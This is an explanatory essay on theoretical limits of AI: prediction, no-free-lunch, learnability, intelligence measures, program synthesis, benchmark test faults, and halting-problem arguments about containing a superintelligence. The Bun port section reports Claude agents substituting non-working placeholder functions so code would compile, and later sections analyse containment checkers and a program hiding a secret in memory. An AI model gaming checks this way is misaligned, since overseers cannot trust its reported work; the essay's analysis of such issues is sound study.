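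The limit still matters in practice because the short predictor is far too slow to use. After 50 bits, it may need about 5 × 10^30 steps to predict the next one, which would take 160,000 years at 10^18 steps a second. A predictor with limited time can fail on sequences that are quick to produce, and Legg notes that a version of his theorem holds when the measure of complexity takes running time into account. Ciphers rely on this, since a short program with a secret key can quickly produce bits that no known method can predict in reasonable time without the key.

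The theorem extends to agents that learn from rewards. These agents have to predict which actions will bring rewards, so Legg concludes that very powerful agents must also be complex.

### Why search and prediction differ

A few lines of code can solve every checkable problem that has a solution, even though no finite program can predict every sequence.

Levin search gets extra information from the check. It can run a million wrong programs without harm, because it only prints an answer that passes. It also doesn't need to know which programs will never stop, since one success ends the search. A predictor has to answer every time, before the next bit reveals which programs were wrong. In Legg's construction, the predictor uses a number h to determine how many programs to wait for, and storing h takes up most of the predictor's length.

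The opposite-bit procedure also fails against Levin search, because it relies on the predictor always stopping, and Levin search stops only if an answer exists. If a puzzle's only right answer were "anything except what Levin search prints for this puzzle", anything the search printed would be wrong, so it would run forever without printing an answer.

Solomonoff's method has a short definition and learns to predict every computable sequence. This does not contradict Legg's theorem either, because the theorem is about programs and Solomonoff's method is not a program.

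### No free lunch

None of these results establishes how hard it would be to build a system that handles the problems people actually have. There are several arguments that it must be very hard. The most general is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

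Predicting the last bit of a ten-bit sequence from the first nine is a small example. Each nine-bit beginning appears in two of the 1,024 possible sequences, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Any prediction rule is therefore right for exactly 512 sequences, whether it looks for patterns or always predicts 0.

The average gives every possible problem the same weight. Most long sequences are as patternless as coin tosses, so they dominate the average, and no method can do better than chance on them. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that practical problems do not follow this uniform distribution, because the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. Solomonoff's method also does not weight all sequences equally; it gives more weight to those that short programs can print.

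Yampolskiy uses the theorem to argue that human intelligence is not fully general. He quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a device randomly rearranges the million or so nerve fibres that run from one eye to the brain. The signals still carry the same information, but LeCun thinks the person would never learn to see as well as before, even if the change happened in infancy. Vision depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. The example illustrates, but does not prove, that an ability that seems general can rely on a particular arrangement of the data.

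Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI system could get around the theorem by combining many algorithms and choosing among them. But a program that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so its average performance over all problems is the same as any other's. A system can still work well on real problems if its assumptions suit them.

### Is learning human-like behaviour intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. It concludes that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

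The theorem is about learning from examples. An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She has to use them to find a program below a certain length that produces suitable behaviour in new situations. The program only has to beat random choice by a margin that does not shrink too fast as the situations get larger, and she only has to find it with some reasonable probability. Even this task is intractable, according to the theorem.

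The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another that computer scientists believe has none. The other problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, starts with a set of examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. The examples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which case holds. If Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, she could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance.

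Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in this step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample, but Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, nearly always follow the rules of chess. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and that failure would not show which of the two cases is true.

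He also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that machines can already learn. Nothing in its mathematics refers to human behaviour, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to train image classifiers. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would show that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, although this is easy to learn.

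The appendix to the 2024 paper requires the learning method to work for every distribution. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work under that requirement. But the proof then shows only that some functions are quick to calculate and intractable to learn, which was already well known, and it no longer concerns human cognition in particular.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes functions that nobody can learn from examples, because people can carry out algorithms, some of which produce results that are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such algorithms, and that the intermediate steps on the paper may make the learning problem much easier. The algorithms people follow may also be close to existing code that could be part of the training data. Learning to predict a message that somebody has encrypted with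 a secret random key is certainly impossible, but he does not consider that an interesting failure.

A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for the built-in assumptions of real learning methods, which may suit the task. For example, the image classifiers of 2012 used networks designed to exploit relationships between nearby parts of a picture.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as a result about human cognition, but it does not show that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and he does not claim that it does. The question therefore remains open. He compares the problem to logic puzzles in which one has to choose true or false for many variables so that a long list of conditions holds. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every such puzzle, yet every puzzle whose conditions each involve at most two variables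 is easy to solve. Showing that a particular puzzle is hard requires examining that puzzle, and the same applies to learning from human data.

### Kosoy's conjecture about the cost of design

Van Rooij and colleagues asked how hard it is to learn human-like behaviour, while Kosoy, in the forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design*, asked how hard it is to design a general-purpose system. Suppose a measure such as Legg and Hutter's gives every program an intelligence score. Designing a system then means searching for a program with a high score. Kosoy conjectured that the computation needed to find the best program grows exponentially with the program's length, and guessed that finding merely good ones is also hard.

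The main argument compares a general-purpose system to a fast method for solving an NP-complete problem, such as the logic puzzles. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A general-purpose system would be a similar "magic wand", because people could hand it every other problem. Kosoy adds that limiting the running time of the programs in Solomonoff's method to T makes the method computable, but it then takes about T × 2^T time.

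An obvious objection is that evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources. Kosoy answers that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. In an infinite universe, even a very unlikely event happens somewhere, and observers exist only in the places where this one happened. On this account, human intelligence combines a part that evolution could improve gradually with a part that appeared by chance. Engineers could copy the second part from the brain, but they could not design a better one. Kosoy later called this treatment of the evidence from evolution "unforgivably oversimplified".

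One commenter warned against confusing growth rates with the resources actually needed, since a problem can have an exponential worst case and still be easy at every size that matters. Kosoy agreed that human-level AI might be feasible with available resources even if the conjecture is true. Another commenter criticised the post's measure of difficulty, which adds the length of a program that produces the system to the logarithm of its running time. Because of the logarithm, a search lasting 2^100 years would add only about 160 bits, so running time barely affects a measure that is supposed to account for it.

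In discussing the time-limited version of AIXI, one commenter said that the best general agent would take only a few hundred lines of code, and that specialised abilities such as recognising objects or understanding humour are the hard part. Kosoy replied that this agent matches the brain only with a slowdown by a factor of 2^l, where l is the length of a program that emulates the brain. Another commenter argued that this sort of search is optimal only for problems we know nothing about in advance, and that an agent with some built-in knowledge of physics would do better in the real world.

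The conjecture is still an analogy and has not been proved. Finding the best program of a given length may well be exponentially hard, but people who build AI systems do not need the best one. They also have data and existing knowledge to guide the search, while the running time of Levin search is calculated for a search that starts with only the test.

### Hard problems and useful ability

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that even a very capable AI system could not improve itself quickly, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level, a system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new system would be about 70% as intelligent as the one that designed it, so intelligence would decline from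 one system to the next.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern breaks the wider argument into premises and disputes most of them. The argument assumes that intelligent agents mostly face problems that are intractable at large sizes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. It also assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and that these rewards make little difference in the long run.

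Proofs of intractability usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Gwern notes that researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, by 2007 they had found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

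An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. Technologist Nathan Myhrvold argues that computationally hard problems will keep people employed, but he also mentions that programs play chess and Go better than any human. Gwern points out that both games are computationally hard in Myhrvold's sense.

Even if two agents face the same rate of growth, one may be thousands of times faster or have access to many more computers. Complexity theory ignores such constant factors by design. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave people, not a fast method for every NP problem.

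Gwern is right that the argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Its conclusion could still be true, for example if each improvement in AI takes much more work than the last. But Naam's calculation depends on how quickly the difficulty of designing intelligence grows, and no theorem in complexity theory provides that rate.

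## Can what a general-purpose system should do be written down exactly?

A specification of a general-purpose system could describe how it learns, what it should aim for, or what it should do in every case. How it learns is the easiest to specify, because fairly short training code already describes it exactly. But nobody can tell from that code alone whether the model's answers will be right. Judging that also requires a definition of "right", either as one overall aim or as a condition on every output.

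### An aim that fits in one formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns an informal idea of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. As with AIXI, the environment sends an observation and a reward, here a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward if it is right. Guessing one head is best with fair coins, but an agent that keeps count will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

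The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ in a set E. This set contains all environments whose probabilities a program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it also lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, as in Solomonoff's method. An agent that collects the full reward in a 10-bit environment gains about 0.001 from it, while full reward in a 20-bit environment adds only about 0.000001.

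There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

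IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it can only play chess. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better. AIXI has the highest possible score.

So an exact aim for a general-purpose system can be very short. But each environment in the formula sets its own rewards, and E includes environments that reward accurate bookkeeping and others that reward false entries. A high score means an agent is good at getting whatever its environment rewards. Anyone who wants a system to do something in particular still has to specify the reward.

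### Objections to the measure

No program can calculate the score, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate. Legg and Hutter accept this and reply that they are offering a definition, which practical tests can approximate. They compare the score to randomness. A random sequence has no regularities, but a tester can look for only some of them. If mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. This reply works for a definition, but a specification must also let people judge a program right or wrong, and a finite sample of environments gives them only an estimate of the score.

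The score also depends on which universal machine is used to measure complexity. Switching machines changes each complexity by a limited number of bits. But complexity is an exponent in this formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how much the choice of universal machine can affect an agent's score. For any environment, such as the game of chess, one can design a universal machine on which the one-bit program 1 produces that environment and every program for any other environment begins with eleven zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight below 1/1,000, so Deep Blue would easily outscore an agent that learns almost everything except chess. Hibbard also describes an environment that gives AIXI no reward for its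 first n steps and gives another agent the full reward each time. If the new machine favours that environment, the other agent can outscore the original AIXI.

Legg and Hutter expect the differences between reasonable machines to be small, but the formula does not define "reasonable". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) traces several problems with the measure to the lack of a natural universal machine.

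A third objection is that the measure gives too much weight to simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. The figure of 100 depends on the machine, but Hibbard points out that on any machine a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. He argues that short programs deserve more weight in prediction, where programs are possible answers, but that here they are the problems the agent must solve, and longer programs usually pose harder problems. Legg and Hutter note that a complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

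Hibbard concedes that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must shrink towards zero. He therefore proposes a finite set. If all environments of the same size count equally and none returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, as in the "no free lunch" theorem. He suggests instead using programs within a certain range of lengths, written in an ordinary programming language with arithmetic, because their behaviour would resemble the physical world more closely. Any such choice gives an exact measure, but people have to decide which environments matter.

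### Programs from specifications

The alternative to an overall aim is to state a condition that every output must meet and have a machine find a program that meets it. Computer scientists call this program synthesis. No procedure can do it for every specification that some program meets. For any program p, we can ask for a program that prints 1 if p eventually stops and 0 if it never does. A correct program always exists, because it is either the one that just prints 1 or the one that just prints 0. If a procedure always returned a correct program, running that program would tell us whether p stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

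In this example, no general method can check the output. But if a checking program can always determine whether an output is right for a given input, then a program that tries every output until one passes will meet any such specification that can be met, though usually far too slowly. The difficulty with these specifications comes from other requirements, such as speed or a particular form.

Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete*, studies problems that include a grammar, a set of rules about which programs count. The task is to decide whether any allowed program meets the specification. This is harder than the halting problem, and the 3 in the title indicates by how much:

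- A program halts if there is a number of steps after which it stops.
- A program is correct if, for every input, there is a number of steps after which it stops with a right answer.
- A synthesis problem has a solution if there is a program such that, for every input, there is such a number of steps.

Each line adds another "there is" or "for every", which makes the problem one level harder. Even a magical device that could tell whether any given program was correct would not settle every synthesis problem. Someone could use it to test the allowed programs one by one, but the search would never end if none of them was correct.

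Banning loops does not help. *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) proves this with a grammar in which each rule copies one instruction of some other program. The specification requires only that a variable h end up as 1, which would normally take one line of code. In this grammar, only the copy of the "halt" instruction can set h, so some allowed program meets the specification if and only if the original program halts.

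Other restrictions do make synthesis easier. If a program only has to be right on a finite list of examples, Kim shows that the problem becomes only as hard as the halting problem. A search will then find a suitable program if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. Any program it finds may also be wrong on other inputs. If all values come from a finite set, *Unrealizability Logic* shows that a procedure can always determine whether a solution exists, even for programs with loops. The number of cases can still be huge, since two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible combinations.

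### Does this limit AI programming?

*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, uses results of this kind to argue that language models will not make programming obsolete. It responds to Matt Welsh, who predicted in January 2023 that AI systems would replace most software and write the rest.

The column points out that synthesis is hard even for simple specification languages. One such language describes a function only by its type, meaning the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. In 1979, Richard Statman proved that deciding whether a function of a given type exists in a small formal language is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems take exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved it. The column adds that synthesis from English can be no easier, because formal specification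 languages are in effect parts of English. It concludes that expecting ChatGPT and similar software to overcome these limits would be unreasonable.

According to the column, a specification of size n requires about 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 symbols. This estimate describes the hardest specifications of each size, and the theorem does not establish how often people ask for those. A specification of sorting can be about 100 symbols long, and beginners write sorting programs. The estimate would also apply to human programmers if a program could simulate them, and they have written operating systems.

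If the general belief about PSPACE is right, the results rule out a tool that quickly returns a correct program for every specification that has one, but not a tool that succeeds on most requests. The column accepts that language models sometimes write reasonable code, but does not count this as synthesis because nothing guarantees that the code is correct.

It also describes synthesis tools that work within narrow limits. Programmers have long used regular expressions, short patterns that describe sets of strings, to generate parts of compilers. These tools are fast because the notation can express so little. English can express almost anything, but it is ambiguous. This objection is harder to answer than the one about complexity, because a faster computer does not help when a request has two meanings.

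### Can a model of people serve as the specification?

One way to avoid writing a condition for every case is to require that the system behave as a competent person would. An exact version of this would need a mathematical model of people. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that there can be no such model, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible:

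1. Such a system would need intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of the original.
4. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict a complex system in this way.

They compare the project to building a perpetual motion machine and think that even the general intelligence of a crow is out of reach. They argue that modeling complex systems would require a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded such a discovery would never happen.

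Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have confused two meanings of "cannot". Their evidence shows at most that nobody knows how to model complex systems fully with current mathematics, but their conclusion requires that no method could ever do it. Turing's work on the halting problem supports a claim that strong by deriving a contradiction, and Landgrebe and Smith derive none. Rapaport adds that the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof, and that people before Newton and Leibniz could have dismissed calculus in the same way.

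He also rejects the second premise. A program can produce the same results as a person without copying how the brain produces them, and people themselves act on incomplete models of the world. Self-driving cars, for example, could be worth having if they had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if nobody could prove them perfectly safe.

Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport observes that ChatGPT arguably responds this way already, although he denies that it understands what it produces.

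Rapaport is right that the book does not prove a mathematical impossibility. His reply makes it more plausible that a general-purpose system could work, but it does not specify one exactly. If an imperfect model of people is good enough to build a useful system, people may use the system without ever having an exact statement of what it should do. Some specifications do not need a model of people; the two conditions for sorting, for example, do not mention how a person sorts.

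An argument from an online forum is meant to supply the missing contradiction. A person can respond to any answer by asking "why?" again, so the programmer of a human-level system must decide when it should accept an answer and when it should keep asking. According to the argument, no rule can settle this for every input without solving the halting problem, so such a system is impossible to program.

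Programmers can write a program without being able to predict what all programs will do. They can tell the system to stop after five questions, when an answer repeats an earlier one, or when it runs out of time. These rules may be crude, but they are easy to write. Programmers can even write a program without knowing whether it will stop. One example is a program that searches for an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. The halting problem rules out a general method for predicting whether programs stop, but the system doesn't need such a method to ask questions.

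### How often are real specifications wrong?

In everyday software development, tests often take the place of a specification. SWE-bench Verified uses tests this way for 500 programming problems for AI systems, each taken from a real issue in an open-source project. The AI system receives a description of the issue and the existing code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the system does not have access to.

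OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, the program had to use type information in its diagrams, but the tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.

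The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The faulty problems make up about 16% of all 500, and nobody audited the other 362. The selection also favours finding tests that are too strict, because models easily pass tests that are too lenient and those problems never come up for review. Even so, the result is striking, because three experts had already checked every problem to remove faults like these.

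OpenAI then recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher marked 200 tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An individual's audit of the whole collection, described in *SWE bench pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The figures differ partly because a solvable task can still be broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

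Writing the specification in a formal language does not prevent this, as the ladder program that Silva and colleagues examined showed.

### What specified the Bun port?

In May 2026, the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the agents, all running a version of Anthropic's Claude, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but some outside evidence is consistent with his statement that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code now includes the Rust version. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release.

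Sumner wanted Bun to behave the same after the port, so the old code determined the right behaviour in almost every case. The port had no separate formal specification, but the old code was in effect an exact one, more than half a million lines long and already written by people. A request for entirely new software comes with no such specification.

The old code was not right in every case, however, because the port was meant to fix some of its faults. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in handling memory, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so its rules provided another part of the specification. Those rules do not fully apply to code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which made up about 4% of the new version.

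The main check on behaviour was Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run on both versions. On Linux it makes about 1.4 million checks, and the new version passed the whole suite before Sumner accepted it. But Bun has to handle an unlimited number of JavaScript programs, and the tests cover only a sample of what those programs can do.

At one stage, the instruction was to get all parts of the new code to compile. Claude replaced faulty functions with placeholders that compiled but did not do what the functions were supposed to do. Sumner changed the reviewing agents' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds.

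After finishing the port, the team began testing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on automatically generated inputs. Over 100 billion runs exposed bugs that led to about 15 proposed fixes. Some of these bugs may have come from the Zig version, in which case the port faithfully followed a specification that was wrong.

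## Why can no program check every other program?

The Bun team's tests could not rule out bugs, and no verifier could do so for every program. Even if the specification requires only that a program eventually stop, no verifier that always finishes is both sound and complete.

### The halting problem

Suppose somebody has written a Python function `halts(p, x)`, which takes the text of any program p and any input x and always finishes. It returns True if p eventually stops on x, and False if p runs forever. A few more lines are enough to defeat it:

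```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

1. `contrary` receives the text of a program p and uses `halts` to find out whether p would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If the result is True, `contrary` enters an endless loop. If it is False, `contrary` stops at once.
3. Now run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` returns True, which means that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` runs forever. If `halts` returns False, `contrary` stops.

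Whichever value `halts` returns, it is wrong about `contrary`, so no program can correctly decide whether every program halts. A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. Adding a special case for `contrary` doesn't help, because the amended checker is a new program with a `contrary` of its own. The proof doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so it also applies to a neural network or a superintelligence, as long as a computer runs it.

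People usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that Turing's paper never mentions halting, and that he designed his machines to run forever. He proved that no program can tell in every case whether another will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. The argument above appeared in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

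### From halting to safety

The same limit applies to questions people care about more. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code alone whether each one may run. One rule is that a program must never open the safe.

Take any program M and any input w, and build a new program from them:

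1. Simulate M on w, without letting the simulation affect anything outside it.
2. If the simulation stops, open the safe.

For any program M and input w, we can write a second program that simulates M on w and opens a safe only if M stops. If a checker could always correctly determine whether a program will open the safe, we could use it to find out whether M stops on w. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker exists. The same argument applies to other actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

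Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. A semantic property depends only on what a program computes, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

The proof uses a program Z that runs forever without producing any output. If Z lacks the property in question, we choose a program Q that has it. For any program M and input w, we can then build a new program that first simulates M on w and then runs Q on its own input. If M stops on w, the new program computes what Q computes, so it has the property. If M runs forever, the new program produces nothing, just like Z, so it lacks the property. A perfect checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If Z has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, and a checker for one is also a checker for the other.

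The theorem applies even to very simple tasks. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of adding 1 to a number. No program can recognise every program that does this, because some of them run an arbitrary computation before adding 1.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Each condition in the theorem leaves something out:

- **It covers only semantic properties.** Whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776 is decidable, as *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* notes, because one can run it for seven steps and see. Counting the lines in a program is also easy.
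- **It covers languages that can express every computation.** In more restricted languages, some of these questions have a general method. For example, a program can always determine whether two regular expressions describe the same set of strings.
- **It covers checkers that have to handle every program.** A single program can still have a proof of its own, within the limits that Gödel's theorem sets.
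- **It covers checkers that always give a correct answer.** A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it does commit itself.

The theorem also doesn't measure how often a checker would fail. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker rather than typical ones. But random programs are a poor sample of the software people write, and a program can be hard to judge even if nobody designed it to be.

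One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture either, so at present nobody can certify this short, readable program as safe.

### Questions harder than halting

Running a program can confirm that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because it might still stop at the next step. No other method can confirm this for every program that runs forever. If one could, running it alongside the program would eventually show either that the program stops or that it never will, which would solve the halting problem, and that problem is unsolvable.

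For some questions, no method can confirm all the "yes" answers or all the "no" answers. Pérez-Acle shows this for the question whether a program stops with an answer on every input, using two programs built from any M and w:

- Program A takes a number n and simulates M on w for n steps. If M has stopped by then, A loops forever. Otherwise A returns 0.
- Program B ignores its input, simulates M on w to the end, and then returns 0.

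A answers every input if and only if M never stops. A method that confirmed every true "yes" would therefore confirm every case in which M never stops, which is impossible. B fails to answer if and only if M never stops, so confirming every true "no" is impossible for the same reason.

Deciding whether two programs compute the same function is at least as hard as deciding whether one program stops on every input. Given any program p, we can write another that runs p on its input, discards the result and returns 0. Program p stops on every input if and only if this new program computes the same function as one that always returns 0.

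| Question | Can a method confirm every "yes"? | Can a method confirm every "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Does p stop on input x? | Yes | No |
| Does p never open the safe? | No | Yes |
| Does p stop on every input? | No | No |
| Do p and q compute the same function? | No | No |

The last two questions are one level harder than halting on the scale Kim used for synthesis problems, so even a device that solved the halting problem would not settle them.

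Turing's main undecidable problem, determining whether a program will print infinitely many digits, is also harder than halting. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that prints a digit each time it finds two primes that differ by 2. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs.

The Bun port was meant to behave like the old version, and whether two programs behave alike is the hardest type of question in the table. The theorem rules out a general tool that takes any two programs and always answers this question correctly. It may still be possible to prove that two particular versions behave alike.

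### Can a program predict whether a superintelligence will do harm?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Containing a superintelligence requires a procedure that takes its program R and an input D, the state of the world, and determines whether running R on D will harm humans. A control program then lets R run only if it will do no harm.
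2. No procedure can determine this for every program and input. The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans, as in the example with the safe.
3. A superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal machine, its input can be arbitrarily complex, and its programming language includes an operation that harms humans.
4. Containment is therefore impossible to compute.

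The second step is correct. The third shows that the result can apply even to a single known system. If R faithfully runs any program it receives, including those that use the harmful operation, no procedure can determine for every input whether R will do harm. Hamkins and Nenu make the same point about halting, which is undecidable even for one fixed universal machine.

But a system can simulate every computation without being able to perform every action. The proof relies on this distinction, since it assumes that the simulated computation is isolated and cannot hurt anyone. A universal machine that cannot open the safe is harmless in that respect, whatever program it runs. The proof must therefore also assume that the system can perform the harmful operation, which does not follow from computability theory. That assumption may be reasonable for a system that talks to people and controls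 equipment, because harm is then not a single instruction that a programmer could remove.

Containment is also defined strictly. The control program must stop R whenever R would do harm and let it run otherwise. A control program that never lets R run prevents all harm from R but does not count as containment. Neither does one that lets R run only after finding a proof of safety, because it will sometimes block a harmless run. The theorem rules out perfect sorting of harmful runs from harmless ones, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

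A checker that approves only programs it can prove safe need never approve a harmful one, and its only errors are refusals of safe programs. Computability theory therefore does not support Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion that the best case is a small but positive error rate. They also argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and is useless for a superintelligence. This may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from their theorem.

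### Does safety depend only on what a program computes?

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could always tell whether a machine is intelligent. They describe the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a machine. That is too broad, because a machine's number of states is a non-trivial property and is easy to check.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses this distinction to reply. Two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds. People might not have called ChatGPT intelligent if it had given the same answers but taken a year over each one. If speed matters to intelligence, then intelligence is not a semantic property and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Fox argues that the same is true of moral behaviour, because a self-driving bus that deliberates for too long before an accident has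 in effect chosen to do nothing. He also argues that a contained machine must not leak secrets while it computes. A program could write a secret into its memory, where someone watching would see it, and erase it before giving a harmless output.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that Rice's theorem applies because safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. Fox concedes that if harm depends only on a machine's outputs, as Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine is harmless.

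Fox is right about the limits of Rice's theorem, but a property outside the theorem can still be undecidable. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the example of leaving a certain part of memory untouched. Rice's theorem does not cover this property, because two programs can compute the same function while only one of them touches that part. But a program can simulate M on w elsewhere in memory and touch that part only if M stops, so a perfect checker for this property would again solve the halting problem.

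Considering only fast programs does not make such a checker possible either. Suppose Q is a fast program that counts as moral. We can build another program that, given an input of n characters, simulates M on w for n steps. If M stops within those steps, the program does something terrible. Otherwise, it does what Q would do. The simulation adds only a little time, so the new program is fast on every input. If M never stops, the program always behaves as well as Q. If M stops after 1,000 steps, the program does the terrible thing whenever its input has at least 1,000 characters. A checker that recognised every fast and moral program would therefore also solve the halting problem. The argument fails only if the definition is so strict that the slight delay disqualifies the program, or if only inputs up to some fixed length matter.

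Fox claims only that Rice's theorem leaves open whether intelligence, containment or morality is decidable. He also tries to prove that properties outside the theorem can be undecidable. His proof has a gap, because it assumes that separate checkers for machines with one state, two states and so on could be combined into a single checker for machines of every size. The memory example shows that his conclusion is still true.

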